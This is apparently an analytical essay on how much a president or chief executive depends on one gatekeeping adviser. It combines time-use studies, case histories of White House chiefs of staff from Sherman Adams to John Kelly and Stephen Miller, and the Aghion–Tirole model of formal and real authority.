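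If the conversion is roughly right, presidents spend about half of this time alone or with White House staff, and the rest with people who don't work for any White House adviser. This somewhat supports the idea that limited attention caps an adviser's power, because a gatekeeper can try to keep legislators and foreign leaders out but can't easily control what they know. The support is weaker than it looks, because a president at a public event or press conference often does most of the talking.

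Sullivan also finds that a president's inner circle is never more than a handful of people. Former chiefs of staff define it as the executive subordinates who see the president at least three times a week on average. It consistently includes the vice-president, the chief of staff, the secretary of state, the national security adviser, the domestic policy adviser, and either the press secretary or the head of congressional liaison. Even these advisers miss most of what the president sees and hears.

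When the economy shrinks or hostilities break out, presidents tend to spend less time alone and with their close aides, and more with experts from the executive agencies. If this pattern holds, close aides have less control over what the president hears when it matters most. But the finding comes from the opening months of only ten presidencies, and Sullivan had too few real crises to analyse statistically.

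### Whether presidents differ

Sullivan concludes that presidents divide their time among their duties in much the same way, whatever they promised beforehand. Beckmann disagrees in *The president's day*, which sorts nearly 40,000 activities on nearly 2,000 days between 1961 and 2008. It finds that presidents have wide discretion and use their time in distinctive ways. The USC Bedrosian Center's *Inside the Oval Office*, the abstract of a talk on the same period, reports from a representative sample of days that the length of the day and its mix of activities both depend greatly on who is president.

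The choice of days may explain part of the disagreement. New presidents face similar ceremonies, appointments and introductory meetings, which could make their first 100 days more alike than the years that follow. Even in those 100 days, the presidents Sullivan studied differed by more than five hours in average workday length. An average across presidents is therefore a poor guide to how much any one of them depended on a single adviser.

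Chiefs of staff seem to account for little of this variation. *Do White House Chiefs of Staff “manage up”?* compares the workdays of nine presidents under 21 chiefs and during one long vacancy. It finds little evidence that the chiefs changed how long presidents worked, how tightly packed their days were, or what the days consisted of. This is mild evidence against the idea that chiefs cut presidents off from the outside world, since doing so ought to change the mix of a president's activities. But the mix would stay the same if a chief replaced one visitor with a friendlier one or rewrote the memo for a meeting.

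### John Sununu's share of the day

John Sununu, George H. W. Bush's first chief of staff, seems to have had far more contact with the president than Sullivan's averages suggest. Pfiffner (1993), in *The President's Chief of Staff*, cites a 1989 *National Journal* article for the estimate that Sununu spent 35 to 45 percent of the day with Bush. He was typically in the Oval Office from 8 to 9:30 a.m. and from 4:30 to 5 p.m., and he saw Bush about ten times a day.

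Bush's workday averaged 14 hours and 40 minutes in his first 100 days. Sununu's share of 35 to 45 percent would be 5.1 to 6.6 hours of a day that long, or 3.5 to 4.5 hours of a ten-hour office day. The shorter day is easier to believe because the two regular sessions account for two hours, but the total used for the percentage is not stated.

Either way, 35 to 45 percent for one man is several times the 11.6 percent that Sullivan gives for all core White House subordinates together. Both numbers can be right, because Sullivan's is an average over eight presidents, including three who began without an effective chief of staff (Lyndon Johnson, Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter), and Bush could have been well above it.

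The two figures also count shared meetings differently. Suppose a president works ten hours, spending one alone with the chief of staff and three with senators, cabinet members or reporters while the chief is in the room. The chief has been with the president for 40 percent of the day. Sullivan's categories add up to 100 percent, and he uses statistical methods to separate overlapping contacts, so most of those three hours would have to count as time with the senators, cabinet members and reporters. The core staff might end up with little more than 10 percent.

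The 40 percent figure is the more useful one for estimating what an adviser can monitor, because the chief hears everything the senators say. But the chief doesn't necessarily shape what he hears, and time in the room leaves him less time for other work. If Sununu worked as long a day as Bush and spent 5.1 to 6.6 hours of it with him, he had 8 to 9.5 hours for everything else, including running the staff. An adviser who is always with the leader has less time to read what the leader is about to receive.

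### Little contact, much coverage

The staff secretary, who controls the president's papers, rarely deals with the president in person, but Sullivan finds that the staff secretary's work is becoming more important because presidents increasingly take advice from formal memos that they read alone. Eisenhower and Kennedy worked alone about four times a day on average, and later presidents about fifteen times. The share of contact that Sullivan classes as seclusion more than doubled, while the share with executive branch officials fell by more than half.

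If a president spent all 175 of those minutes reading at an average speed, he would read about 42,000 words. This is close to the three hours and 43,000 words of the earlier hypothetical example, and one staff secretary could read it all beforehand. If the president spent the rest of the 11.7 hours listening, at 160 words a minute, he would hear another 84,000 words. A staff secretary who had selected or reworded every paper would then have coverage of about a third, or about a half if the president did half of the talking. The same staff secretary would hardly appear in Sullivan's breakdown of contact.

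These figures are upper estimates, since presidents also write and think when they are alone, and some papers bypass the staff secretary. But they may be close for a president who dislikes meetings. Nixon described himself as "a reader, not a buller". Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, recalled that Nixon usually made decisions "in solitude on the basis of memoranda" or with a few close aides.

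An adviser can also shape meetings that a diary records as outside contact, such as a president's meeting with a cabinet secretary. When cabinet secretaries got in to see Nixon, Haldeman would be there taking notes. According to Pfiffner, the staff often presented the agenda to the president in a way that secured the outcome they wanted, not the one the visitor wanted.

Frequent contact may bring little influence. Donald Regan, Reagan's first treasury secretary, complained that he never saw the president alone in his four years at the Treasury and had to learn Reagan's economic views from speeches and newspapers. Sullivan checked the diary and found that the two men were in 58 meetings together in the first 100 days, many with fewer than five people present, which was enough to put Regan in the inner circle. Sullivan thinks it very unlikely that they never discussed the budget, and he is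 probably right. But none of the 58 meetings was one-on-one, which supports part of Regan's complaint, and the diary can't show whether Reagan ever took Regan's advice.

### Chief executives

Business researchers have recorded the time of many more leaders than presidential historians can. The largest of these studies, *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* by Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, covered 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. The research team phoned each executive or a personal assistant every day for a week and noted all activities longer than 15 minutes. The executives spent 70 percent of their time interacting with other people, including by phone and email, mostly with people inside the firm. They spent the other 30 percent on supporting activities such as travelling and preparing for meetings.

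Executives varied widely around these averages. Those in the bottom quarter for meetings spent just over 40 percent of their time in them, and those in the top quarter spent at least 65 percent. Only 17 percent of the firms the team approached took part. The 15-minute threshold also excludes quick questions in a corridor, which might carry a good deal of unfiltered information.

Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School followed fewer executives for longer. They had assistants code the time of 27 chief executives in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for 13 weeks each. Moore (2018) reports in *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules Reveals Executives Need to Improve Their Time* that the executives worked 62.5 hours a week. They spent 61 percent of that time face to face with others and 72 percent in meetings, about 37 a week. All 27 had attended a workshop that Porter and Nohria ran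 for new chief executives of large companies, so they were not a random sample.

According to Bloomberg Opinion, the executives in this study spent 70 percent of their meeting time with subordinates, 3 percent with customers and 1 percent with suppliers. Over a 62.5-hour week, that is more than 31 hours with subordinates, about 80 minutes with customers and less than half an hour with suppliers. Nohria told IESE Business School, in *Time check* (2019), that chief executives spend around 70 percent of their time on internal matters and 30 percent on external ones.

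Chief executives may once have spent a smaller share of their time with subordinates. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg shadowed five chief executives for a week each in 1967 and 1968. They spent 48 percent of their conversation time with subordinates and 17 percent with suppliers and associates. Samples of five and 27 people are too small to establish a trend, as Bloomberg Opinion's columnist admits, and the two studies didn't measure quite the same thing. If the change is real, though, chief executives now get more of their information from people who depend on them for their jobs.

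A chief executive can spend thirty-one hours a week with subordinates without any one of them having high coverage. It is hard for one adviser to mislead a chief executive who hears from ten department heads, each with their own figures. In *Span of Control and Span of Attention*, Bandiera, Prat and colleagues find that chief executives with larger top teams spend more time inside the firm, in planned meetings that bring several departments together. Such meetings let participants contradict one another. The project compared executives' use of time with their companies' organisation charts, and its 2012 working paper, *Span of control and span of activity*, used 65 companies.

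They also find that chief executives spend less time on internal contact when the company has a chief operating officer, who runs its daily business. This is probably because the operating officer deals with the other managers and passes on what the chief executive needs to know. A time log would then show less contact with insiders, even though more of what reaches the chief executive now goes through one of them.

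### What a measurement of coverage would need

All of these studies measure who was with the leader and for how long. To measure coverage directly, a researcher would have to start from the information itself and list everything that reached the leader on a sample of days: each memo, conversation, call and news report. If *w* is the length of an item in words and *s* is the share of it that the adviser selected or reworded, then:

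coverage = sum of (*w* × *s*) / sum of *w*

The lengths of documents are fairly easy to get, and recordings would supply the lengths of some conversations. Finding *s* is harder. For a memo, the researcher would need every draft, a record of who changed what, and the list of papers from which the adviser chose. For a conversation, the researcher would need to know what the speaker had read beforehand. Suppose a leader reads 10,000 words that the adviser has edited and hears 20,000 words from visitors. Coverage is 33 percent if the visitors speak from their own knowledge, but 67 percent if half of what they say comes from a briefing that the adviser also edited. The leader's diary would be the same in both cases.

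The formula also leaves out anything the adviser blocked, because the leader's records don't list memos that never arrived. A researcher would need to compare a log of everything that came into the office with what reached the leader. Presidential libraries hold many of the papers needed for this, and Sullivan's group has already matched the diaries with documents and recordings. But the diaries stay closed for 12 years after an administration ends, so outsiders could not use this method to measure a sitting president's dependence on an adviser.

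High coverage would not prove influence, since a leader may read an adviser's memo and ignore it. Similarly, Bandiera and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't distinguish meetings for exchanging information from meetings for making decisions. To find out whether an adviser's selection of material changed a decision, a researcher would have to compare what the leader chose with it and without it. That comparison is very hard to make for a single president, who makes each decision only once, but much easier in an experiment, where different people can receive different versions of the same briefing.

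## Five White House chiefs of staff and the information that went around them

Histories and news reports describe, often in detail, how particular chiefs of staff controlled what a president saw and heard, and what reached the president anyway. They can't show how the same presidency would have gone under a different chief. Pfiffner singles out four chiefs as domineering: Sherman Adams under Dwight Eisenhower, H. R. Haldeman under Richard Nixon, Donald Regan under Ronald Reagan, and John Sununu under George H. W. Bush. All four resigned under pressure. John Kelly, who became Donald Trump's chief of staff in 2017, set up a similarly strict system.

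If limited attention restrained these chiefs of staff, information should have got past them mainly because they had no time to deal with it. One way to check is to ask, for each piece of information that got past, whether a chief who had unlimited time and could read everything would have stopped it.

### Sherman Adams

Eisenhower's organisation charts gave every cabinet officer direct access to the president, but in practice Adams usually decided who got in and which papers reached the president's desk. He said that only people with important enough business saw Eisenhower, and that "I knew the difference". When cabinet secretaries disagreed, Adams told them to settle the matter themselves or let him settle it, so Eisenhower might never hear the losing side's argument.

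The staff also condensed what Eisenhower read. In Time's *How Nixon's White House Works*, Clark Clifford, an adviser to Democratic presidents, recalls an Eisenhower aide telling him that the staff cut 150-page memoranda to two pages. Clifford replied that if he could write the two pages, "I'd be President instead of Ike". At 500 words a page and an average reading speed, the full memorandum would take more than five hours to read and the summary about four minutes. Adams can't have written many of the summaries himself, so he depended on his staff, with whatever loss of control that involved, but Eisenhower still read only what the staff had written.

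Adams dealt mostly with domestic matters and appointments, so much of what Eisenhower heard about foreign affairs presumably came through other people. In 1958 Congress learned that Adams had accepted gifts from a textile manufacturer and had called regulatory agencies about the man's cases. Eisenhower said publicly that he needed Adams. Republican leaders then told Eisenhower that campaign donors would not give until Adams left. Adams had good reason to block that message, but party leaders could insist on being heard, and more working hours would not have let him stop them.

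The months after Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955 suggest that an adviser's limited hours are a weak restraint when the leader is receiving hardly any information. Pfiffner writes that Adams ran the executive branch virtually by himself for several months. That may be too strong, since Pfiffner also calls the popular image of Adams running the presidency exaggerated. A sick president takes in very little, so an adviser needs little time to handle all of it. Adams was also making decisions for an absent president, which takes delegated authority more than control over papers.

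Adams's successor, General Jerry Persons, said he let more people see Eisenhower and gave him more details. Persons served the same president and had the same number of hours in the day, so Adams probably filtered more tightly by choice.

### H. R. Haldeman's system

In December 1968, a month before Nixon took office, Haldeman gathered the future White House staff and explained how papers would reach the president. "Nothing goes to the president that is not completely staffed out first," he said, according to notes by the speechwriter William Safire that HistoryNet quotes. To staff out a paper, aides had to check its accuracy and form, look for related material, coordinate with other offices, and have someone competent in the field review it.

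Haldeman then warned the staff about end-running, in which an official meets the president privately, without going through the chief of staff, and comes away with a decision that nobody else has examined. He called this the main occupation of 98 percent of the bureaucracy. He told his staff not to let anyone do it and not to do it themselves, "or we'll miss you at the White House".

Several routines backed up the ban:

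- **Paper.** Staff clipped a red square to urgent memos, and each key aide who saw a document initialled it. Everyone knew the deadlines. One aide told Time that if he had something ready by 2 p.m., Nixon would see it that night.
- **Meetings.** Haldeman gave Nixon a dossier on everyone he was due to see that day. Haldeman's habit of sitting in and taking notes left him with a record of what each visitor had asked for and what Nixon had answered, so a cabinet secretary could not easily claim a private promise afterwards.
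- **Deadlines.** Every staff project had a due date. As it approached, someone reminded the staff member or his secretary. If the work was late or poor, the reminders became harsher until Haldeman was satisfied.
- **Telephones.** Lyndon Johnson had shown visitors a console with 60 buttons. Nixon had three direct lines, to Haldeman, to the domestic adviser John Ehrlichman and to Henry Kissinger. Only four cabinet members could count on getting through to him at any time.

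This system saved Haldeman a lot of reading because other people checked the papers, and the initials showed him who had checked them. He could spend his time on work that was late or bad, much as Alfred Sloan worked "on exceptions" at General Motors.

Haldeman denied that he isolated Nixon and pointed out that the Postmaster General had no trouble getting in during a postal strike. Larry Higby, Haldeman's aide, says that Haldeman tried to get more people in to see the president and that Nixon refused. Higby was loyal to Haldeman, but other evidence supports his account. Kissinger described Nixon's isolation as a "self-imposed cocoon". The Nixon Foundation's *Effective Use of the President's Time* (2010) lists memos from Nixon to Haldeman about scheduling and briefings, so the president helped run the system himself.

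Nixon's isolation, much like Eisenhower's illness, looks like evidence against the attention cap, because one adviser can easily shape nearly everything that reaches a leader who takes in little. According to Time, Nixon would much rather spend three minutes reading a memo than fifteen minutes listening to someone. Three minutes of reading covers about 700 words, and fifteen minutes of talk about 2,400. By choosing the memo, Nixon cut what his staff had to control by about 70 percent and moved the rest onto paper, where they could edit it.

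Some people still got past Haldeman, mainly Charles Colson, an aide who met Nixon privately. Haldeman had got used to ignoring some of Nixon's angrier orders and explaining why a day or two later. In the summer of 1971 he shelved an order to break into the Brookings Institution, a think tank that Nixon believed was holding stolen documents. Nixon increasingly gave such orders to Colson, who was less squeamish. He did so because Haldeman said no, so Haldeman could not have prevented it by working longer hours.

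Ehrlichman, in theory Haldeman's partner, also set up a secret intelligence unit inside the White House, known as the Plumbers. He did so after the *New York Times* enraged Nixon by publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Staffing out could not have kept the story from Nixon, because it was in the newspaper.

Within days of the Watergate arrests, Haldeman and Nixon were discussing how to pay off the burglars. Pfiffner writes that nobody in the White House ever doubted that they would cover up the break-in, and that Haldeman's system reinforced Nixon's worst tendencies. At a conference in 1986, Haldeman blamed the scandal on the fact that "the system was not followed", an explanation that flattered him because he had designed the system.

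### Donald Regan and Nancy Reagan

In Reagan's first term, no single aide controlled what reached him. James Baker was chief of staff, Edwin Meese was in charge of policy, and Michael Deaver managed the president's public appearances and was trusted by both Reagans. A memo that Baker and Meese initialled gave Baker control of the paper flow and the schedule, but let both men attend any meeting Reagan attended, if Reagan agreed. Their rivalry helped inform Reagan. Richard Darman, who controlled the paper flow under Baker, thought the president learned much more about reality from seeing them disagree.

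At the start of the second term, Baker swapped jobs with Donald Regan, the treasury secretary. Meese, Deaver and Darman left the White House around the same time. Regan took over access, scheduling, papers, public appearances, appointments and phone calls. Reagan did not resist, and Regan could not recall him cancelling an appointment or complaining about an item on his schedule. Regan's coverage must have risen sharply, mostly because the other gatekeepers had gone and the president was passive.

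Regan also weakened his own position by bringing timid assistants from the Treasury, whom other staff called "the Mice", and refusing to tolerate rivals for influence. Sununu later did something similar, and people joked that "John Sununu and a thousand interns" ran the White House. Deputies can greatly extend a gatekeeper's reach, but a deputy good enough to summarise a difficult paper may also be good enough to take the gatekeeper's job. A chief who fears this has to do more of the reading himself, so here lack of time probably did matter.

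Regan could not control Nancy Reagan's influence on her husband. She stepped in when she thought his safety or reputation was at stake, rather than on every policy. She played a part in the departure of three cabinet secretaries and several White House aides. She also influenced the schedule, which Regan supposedly controlled. Regan wrote that she cleared almost every major move with an astrologer in San Francisco, so staff sometimes had to change the president's plans at the last minute. He wrote this after she had helped push him out, so he may have exaggerated how often it happened.

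Regan had less success with foreign policy. He wanted the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, to report through him. Brent Scowcroft, who later held McFarlane's job, gave this as one reason McFarlane quit. The Tower Board, which investigated the secret arms sales to Iran, found that Regan had attended almost all the relevant meetings and held him partly responsible for the disaster. Regan replied that he had no control over foreign policy. He resigned in February 1987, after Nancy Reagan's office leaked the name of his replacement.

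With twice as much time, Regan might have read more of the papers on Iran, but he still could not have sat in on the Reagans' conversations at home.

### John Sununu and the post office box

Before he took office, Sununu told the *Boston Globe* that he would be a "strong doorkeeper". He insisted that Robert Teeter, whom Bush wanted as deputy chief of staff, should not see the president alone, and Teeter turned the job down. As chief, Sununu spent well over a third of the day with Bush, by one estimate. He also blocked access to Bush in a way that took him almost no time. Time's *If Sununu Answers, Hang Up* reports that he had a junior aide return the calls of Bush's longtime confidants, tell them what to do and answer their letters to the president.

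*Time* and *Newsweek* reported that senior advisers were so frustrated at being cut off from Bush that he opened a post office box near his summer home in Kennebunkport, Maine, where they could write to him without Sununu seeing the letters. Louis Sullivan, the health secretary, confirmed on television that he had used the box. He quickly added that he had no trouble meeting Bush on policy and had used it only for "political advice". Sidney Blumenthal, though, reports in *So Long, Sununu* (1992) that Sununu stopped Sullivan from speaking to the president about civil rights.

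Bush's advisers needed the box because Sununu was catching their messages. If he had been too busy to look at the mail, they could have written to the White House. So the box isn't evidence of an attention cap, even though it got information past him. A chief of staff who read twice as fast would have given them more reason to use it, and he still couldn't have opened mail that went to Maine. The box worked because Bush wanted to hear from these people and was willing to keep the box secret from Sununu.

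Bush also spent a lot of time on the phone. Blumenthal quotes Chuck Douglas, a Republican congressman and an old enemy of Sununu's, who had heard that Bush made two hundred calls a week. At five minutes each, that would be nearly 17 hours a week, which is a lot for a chief of staff to listen to. Sununu's limited time may have helped these calls get around him, but Douglas was repeating a rumour, and Bush chose whom to call. Pfiffner thinks that Bush's calls and his friendships with cabinet members kept him from becoming isolated.

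Sununu thought that the president decided how much power a chief of staff had. In the Miller Center's *Interview with John H. Sununu* (2011), an oral history recorded in 2000, he compares a president to a poker player. Some presidents let the chief see all five of their cards, some show three, and some show only the backs. Sununu had a reason to favor this view, since many people accused him of seizing too much power, but it fits how his time in the job ended. In November 1991 the president's son George W. Bush told him that prominent Republicans considered him a burden, and within a week the Los Angeles Times' *Sununu Quits to Avoid Being Campaign Drag* (1991) reported his resignation.

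### John Kelly's two memos

When John Kelly started as chief of staff on 31 July 2017, people were wandering in and out of the Oval Office all day. Axios' *John Kelly cuts down on Infowars, Charles Johnson stories* describes visitors slipping news stories onto Trump's desk, including one that accused a former deputy chief of staff of leaking. Friends outside the government texted Trump's bodyguard, Keith Schiller, and often got a quick call back from the president, according to a report quoted by Political Wire (2017).

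On 21 August Kelly and the staff secretary, Rob Porter, sent the staff two memos. *Kelly's new mission*, a *New York Times* report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, explains what they required. Anything meant for Trump, including news articles, policy papers and agency reports, had to go first to Porter for vetting and then to Kelly for approval. Draft executive orders had to go through the White House Counsel's Office and the relevant agencies before Kelly approved them. The second memo set out a process for policy decisions, so that Trump would hear every side of an issue.

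Kelly also required visitors to have appointments. He made exceptions for Trump's wife and 11-year-old son, and for Trump's daughter Ivanka when she came as a daughter rather than as staff. Friends who used to phone Trump directly now had to go through Kelly, and their calls did not always reach the president. Elizabeth Drew writes in a September 2017 commentary that Kelly listened in on most of Trump's calls during office hours.

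These rules were ordinary. The Week's *John Kelly is trying to filter what documents land on Trump's desk* quotes a former aide to George W. Bush who called the process "tried and true", and reports that the Obama White House also filtered documents through the staff secretary. Kelly's predecessor, Reince Priebus, had issued similar guidelines, but the staff never took them seriously. Officials told the *Times* that colleagues were more reluctant to cross Kelly, a retired Marine general. His rules worked better because he had more authority, and there is no sign that he had more time.

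It seems that Kelly and Porter could keep up with the documents going to the president, though Kelly had many other duties and surely skimmed. Both had to approve each document, so having two of them didn't double how much they could handle, but one person can read as much as a president does.

Most of the information that got past them was not on paper. Trump watched cable news in the mornings with no aides present. Ten days after the memos, the *Washington Post* reported that he was calling business friends and his former strategist Stephen Bannon on his personal phone when Kelly wasn't around (Goddard, 2017, *Trump Bypasses Kelly By Calling Bannon and Others*). Another *Post* report, reprinted in the Valley News, says that Trump and Bannon spoke as often as several times a week. Trump usually placed the calls, because incoming ones went through Kelly.

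In December the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump had called aides to the residence in the evening, given them assignments and asked them not to tell Kelly. According to the extract in Political Wire (2017), aides refused at least once because they did not want to get into trouble with Kelly. He therefore had somewhat more influence over conversations he did not attend when they involved people who worked for him, which Bannon no longer did.

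Kelly's absences are the best evidence for an attention cap in the five cases. If a president is awake for 17 hours a day and his chief stays close to him for 12 hours a day, six days a week, the chief misses 47 of the president's 119 waking hours each week, or about 40 percent. Deputies could cover those hours in shifts, but only if the president let them into his home in the evening, and Trump was using the evenings to get away from Kelly. Kelly seems to have accepted this. Roll Call's *Kelly Admits Missteps With White House Aides’ Clearances* says he told reporters he saw his job as managing the process and the staff, not the president.

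In January 2018 Kelly banned staff and guests from using personal phones in the West Wing (Fortune, 2018). He cited security, but the ban would also have made it harder for anyone to relay messages to Trump as Schiller had. The following month Porter, the other man in Kelly's two-man system, resigned over allegations of domestic abuse.

### Susie Wiles and Stephen Miller

Trump's second term lets us compare two chiefs of staff under the same president. Trapnell (2026), in *Stephen Miller is already a different chief of staff to Susie Wiles*, writes that the press often portrayed Wiles as managing access to Trump and helping control the information that reached him. Miller, who replaced her on 9 November 2026, has told associates that he won't do this. He expects advisers to keep moving in and out of an Oval Office that aides have compared to Grand Central Terminal, according to the report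 quoted in Political Wire's *Stephen Miller Won’t Limit Access to Trump* (2026).

Other early reports suggest that Miller still wants control, but over different people. Political Wire's *Inside Stephen Miller’s First Week as Trump’s Chief of Staff* (2026) quotes CNN as saying that he moved quickly to consolidate his power in the White House and planned to overhaul its procedures. The Jerusalem Post's *Stephen Miller tightens White House rules on lobbyist access* reports that he now requires prior approval for meetings with lobbyists about policy. But Trapnell reports that he gave cabinet secretaries more say over their own public messages.

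A chief could leave the president's door open and still influence what visitors say by controlling whom the staff talk to beforehand. It is too early to tell whether Miller is doing this, because he has been in the job for less than a month and much of the evidence comes from unnamed people describing his intentions.

### What more hours would have stopped

The table lists the main ways in which information or advice got past the five chiefs.

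| What got past | Chief | Would unlimited hours have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Republican leaders' warning about donors | Adams | No, they could insist on being heard |
| Colson's private meetings | Haldeman | No, Nixon wanted them |
| The Pentagon Papers | Haldeman | No, they were in the newspaper |
| Nancy Reagan's advice | Regan | No, he couldn't follow Reagan home |
| The Kennebunkport box | Sununu | No, Bush opened it to avoid him |
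| Bush's phone calls | Sununu | Some, if Bush had let him listen |
| Trump's television | Kelly | No, Trump would not give it up |
| Trump's evening calls and assignments | Kelly | Some, if Trump had let him stay |

The president's own wishes best explain why information went around the chief of staff. The chief's lack of time helps to explain only what reached Bush through his calls and Trump in the evenings, and even with more time, the chief would have needed the president's permission to step in. Rival aides mattered mostly when the president backed them, as Nixon backed Colson. News reports reached the president regardless of the chief, unless the president relied on his staff for news too.

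Bad news about the gatekeepers themselves also tended to reach the president. Party leaders complained to Eisenhower about Adams, Nancy Reagan turned against Regan, and the Bush family heard about Sununu from Republicans who refused to work with him. Roll Call reports that by February 2018 Trump was asking friends about a replacement for Kelly. An adviser who offends enough powerful people gives them a reason to find another route to the leader, a reason they would not have if the adviser were polite.

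The table probably understates how much limited attention matters, because it includes only channels that somebody noticed. Limited attention should weaken a gatekeeper's control most over what other officials read before they see the president, and journalists don't write stories about reports that the chief of staff didn't read.

### Controlling a few issues thoroughly

Even where limited attention restrains a gatekeeper, it may not protect the leader on the issues the gatekeeper cares about most. Blumenthal describes Sununu fighting every compromise on a civil rights bill, keeping Bush from taking a stand on global warming, and joining the budget director to kill plans for an industrial policy. Sununu did not need to control everything Bush read to do this. A chief can pick a few subjects, learn them better than anyone else in the room, and leave the rest alone.

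A gatekeeper has enough time for this strategy. Suppose a president makes ten decisions a year that a gatekeeper really cares about, and the gatekeeper spends 30 hours studying each one. That takes 300 hours, or a tenth of the year for someone who works 60 hours a week for 50 weeks. In 30 hours the gatekeeper could read about 430,000 words on each decision, the length of five or six of the 150-page memoranda that Eisenhower's staff condensed. So even a gatekeeper without deputies to sort the papers can shape a few issues thoroughly.

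This is a serious objection to relying on the cap, but gatekeepers can't always choose which issues will matter. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Sununu knew almost nothing about military or foreign affairs. Blumenthal reports that Sununu asked at one meeting where Mecca was, and that Bush often left him out of the small group that planned the war. Sununu, however, told the Miller Center that he was in the inner circle on foreign policy. Blumenthal was hostile to Sununu and used many unnamed sources, while Sununu had his own reputation to protect. If Blumenthal is right, Sununu's narrow expertise reduced his influence over the most important decision of Bush's presidency.

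Concentrating on a few issues can also make a gatekeeper's bias easier to spot. Pfiffner thinks Bush knew enough about policy to correct for Sununu's conservatism, which Sununu made no effort to hide. Bush eventually signed a civil rights bill, although Sununu had worked hard to stop one. This safeguard depends on the leader knowing the subject or knowing what the adviser wants. Reagan, who asked few questions and tended to trust what people told him, would have found it harder to correct for a biased adviser.

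### Filtering that leaves no trace

All of these stories became public because something went wrong. The public knew for certain about the post office box only because a cabinet secretary admitted to it on television. Trump's evening meetings became known because someone told a reporter. When a gatekeeper successfully blocks a memo, even the person who wrote it may assume that the president read it and disagreed. Time reported that many ideas never reached Nixon's desk, but didn't list them.

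Uneven reporting could badly distort any estimate of how often gatekeepers fail. Suppose a chief tries to keep 100 items from the president and five get through. Reporters find out about four of those five, because somebody boasts or complains, but about only two of the 95 that the chief stopped. The public record then contains four failures and two successes, so the chief appears to have failed two-thirds of the time, when the true rate was one in twenty. Failures could also be undercounted, since a leader and a friend who both keep quiet can use a back channel for years without anyone finding out.

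The choice of cases adds to the problem. Pfiffner chose his four chiefs because they were domineering, and all of them made enemies who were happy to talk. He thinks James Baker did the job better, and Baker's methods drew far fewer complaints. When Baker and Meese divided the work, Baker took the schedule and the paper flow, while Meese took policy. Pfiffner concludes that Baker had the advantage in policy debates, even though Meese's role looked stronger on paper, because control of the process often determined the outcome.

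## Models of a leader who depends on one adviser

Economists can change one thing at a time in a mathematical model, which they can't do with the history of a real presidency, but the model requires assumptions that no real office meets exactly.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate, here called the leader and the adviser, face several possible projects. At first neither knows what any project is worth. The leader finds out with probability *E* and the adviser with probability *e*, and each can raise their own probability with more effort. Some projects would be disastrous, so a person who has learned nothing will not pick one at random.

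What happens next depends on who is informed:

- An informed leader chooses the project that suits the leader best, whatever the adviser recommends.
- If only the adviser is informed, the adviser recommends the project that suits the adviser best. The leader approves it, because on average that is better for the leader than doing nothing.
- If neither is informed, nothing happens.

The adviser therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If *e* is 0.8 and *E* is 0.6, this is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If *E* falls to 0.2 because the leader looks into fewer things, the probability doubles to 0.64, even though the adviser has no new knowledge or powers.

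The leader's approval makes sense only if the leader's and adviser's interests overlap somewhat. Aghion and Tirole call the degree of overlap congruence, *α*. If the leader's favourite project is worth *B* to the leader, the adviser's favourite is worth *αB* to the leader on average. In the simplest version, *α* is the probability that they have the same favourite. Aghion and Tirole assume that *α* is above zero and that the adviser's favourite never harms the leader. If it might, the leader could withhold approval until the adviser produced evidence ruling out the harmful projects, but this works only if the leader can check the evidence.

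### How each responds to the other

The example above held *e* at 0.8 while *E* fell, but in the full model each person's effort depends on the other's. The adviser works harder when the leader is less likely to overrule him or her, and the leader checks less when the adviser is well informed and has similar interests. The leader increases effort until its marginal disutility equals (1 − *αe*)*B*. The adviser increases effort until his or her own marginal disutility equals (1 − *E*)*b*, where *b* is the adviser's gain from his or her favourite project.

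The size of this effect depends on the cost of effort. Purely for illustration, suppose that *B* and *b* are both 1, that *α* is 0.5, and that the cost of effort rises with the square of the probability of being informed. The leader's cost is 0.625*E*² with time to spare and twice that when busy. The adviser's cost is 0.5*e*² if reading comes easily and twice that if it doesn't.

| Leader | Adviser | *E* | *e* | Adviser's real authority | Leader's gain, less effort |
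|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has time | Reads easily | 0.67 | 0.33 | 11% | 0.44 |
| Busy | Reads easily | 0.25 | 0.75 | 56% | 0.45 |
| Busy | Reads with difficulty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 22% | 0.31 |

When the leader becomes busy, the adviser's real authority rises from 11 to 56 percent. Most of this increase comes from the adviser working harder in response. Without that extra effort, real authority would rise only to 22 percent.

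The last two rows show that an adviser's limited attention limits the adviser's power in this model. An adviser who finds reading more of an effort is informed about fewer decisions. Halving that effort raises the adviser's real authority from 22 to 56 percent, and the leader checks a little less. But the leader is worse off with the less attentive adviser, gaining 0.31 instead of 0.45, because that adviser misses many things that a better-informed one would have found.

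### Why leaders might choose to be overloaded

The first two rows also show that doubling the cost of the leader's research leaves the leader slightly better off, because the adviser's extra work outweighs the loss of control.

Aghion and Tirole derive a related result for a superior with many subordinates. They call a firm overloaded if hiring one more subordinate would reduce its profit, assuming everyone already there behaved as before. In fact, the other subordinates would show more initiative, because they would know that the superior had less time to interfere. At the most profitable number of subordinates, the gain from this extra initiative exactly offsets the direct loss from the last hire. The direct loss must therefore be greater than zero, so a firm that maximizes profit is always overloaded.

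Subordinates would not believe a superior who instead promised to stay out of their way, since a superior with free time would be tempted to check their work. For the same reason, Aghion and Tirole reject the idea of a superior who commits to playing golf.

So a leader who has no time to check an adviser's work isn't necessarily making a mistake. This is less reassuring when congruence is low. If *α* is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the same doubling of the leader's costs raises the adviser's real authority from 6 to 43 percent and cuts the leader's gain from 0.41 to 0.28. The result also concerns subordinates who find new projects, whereas a gatekeeper who mostly passes on other people's work has less initiative for the leader to encourage.

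### Deadlines and background knowledge

Aghion and Tirole also consider urgent decisions. Waiting gives the leader time to investigate a proposal but delays its benefits. The sooner the proposal will become obsolete, the less the leader investigates, and a leader who trusts the adviser enough approves it without checking. An adviser with a self-serving proposal might therefore hold it back until there is little time to examine it. White House staff secretaries are well placed to do this because they influence when papers reach the president. A leader who expected such delays would look harder at late proposals.

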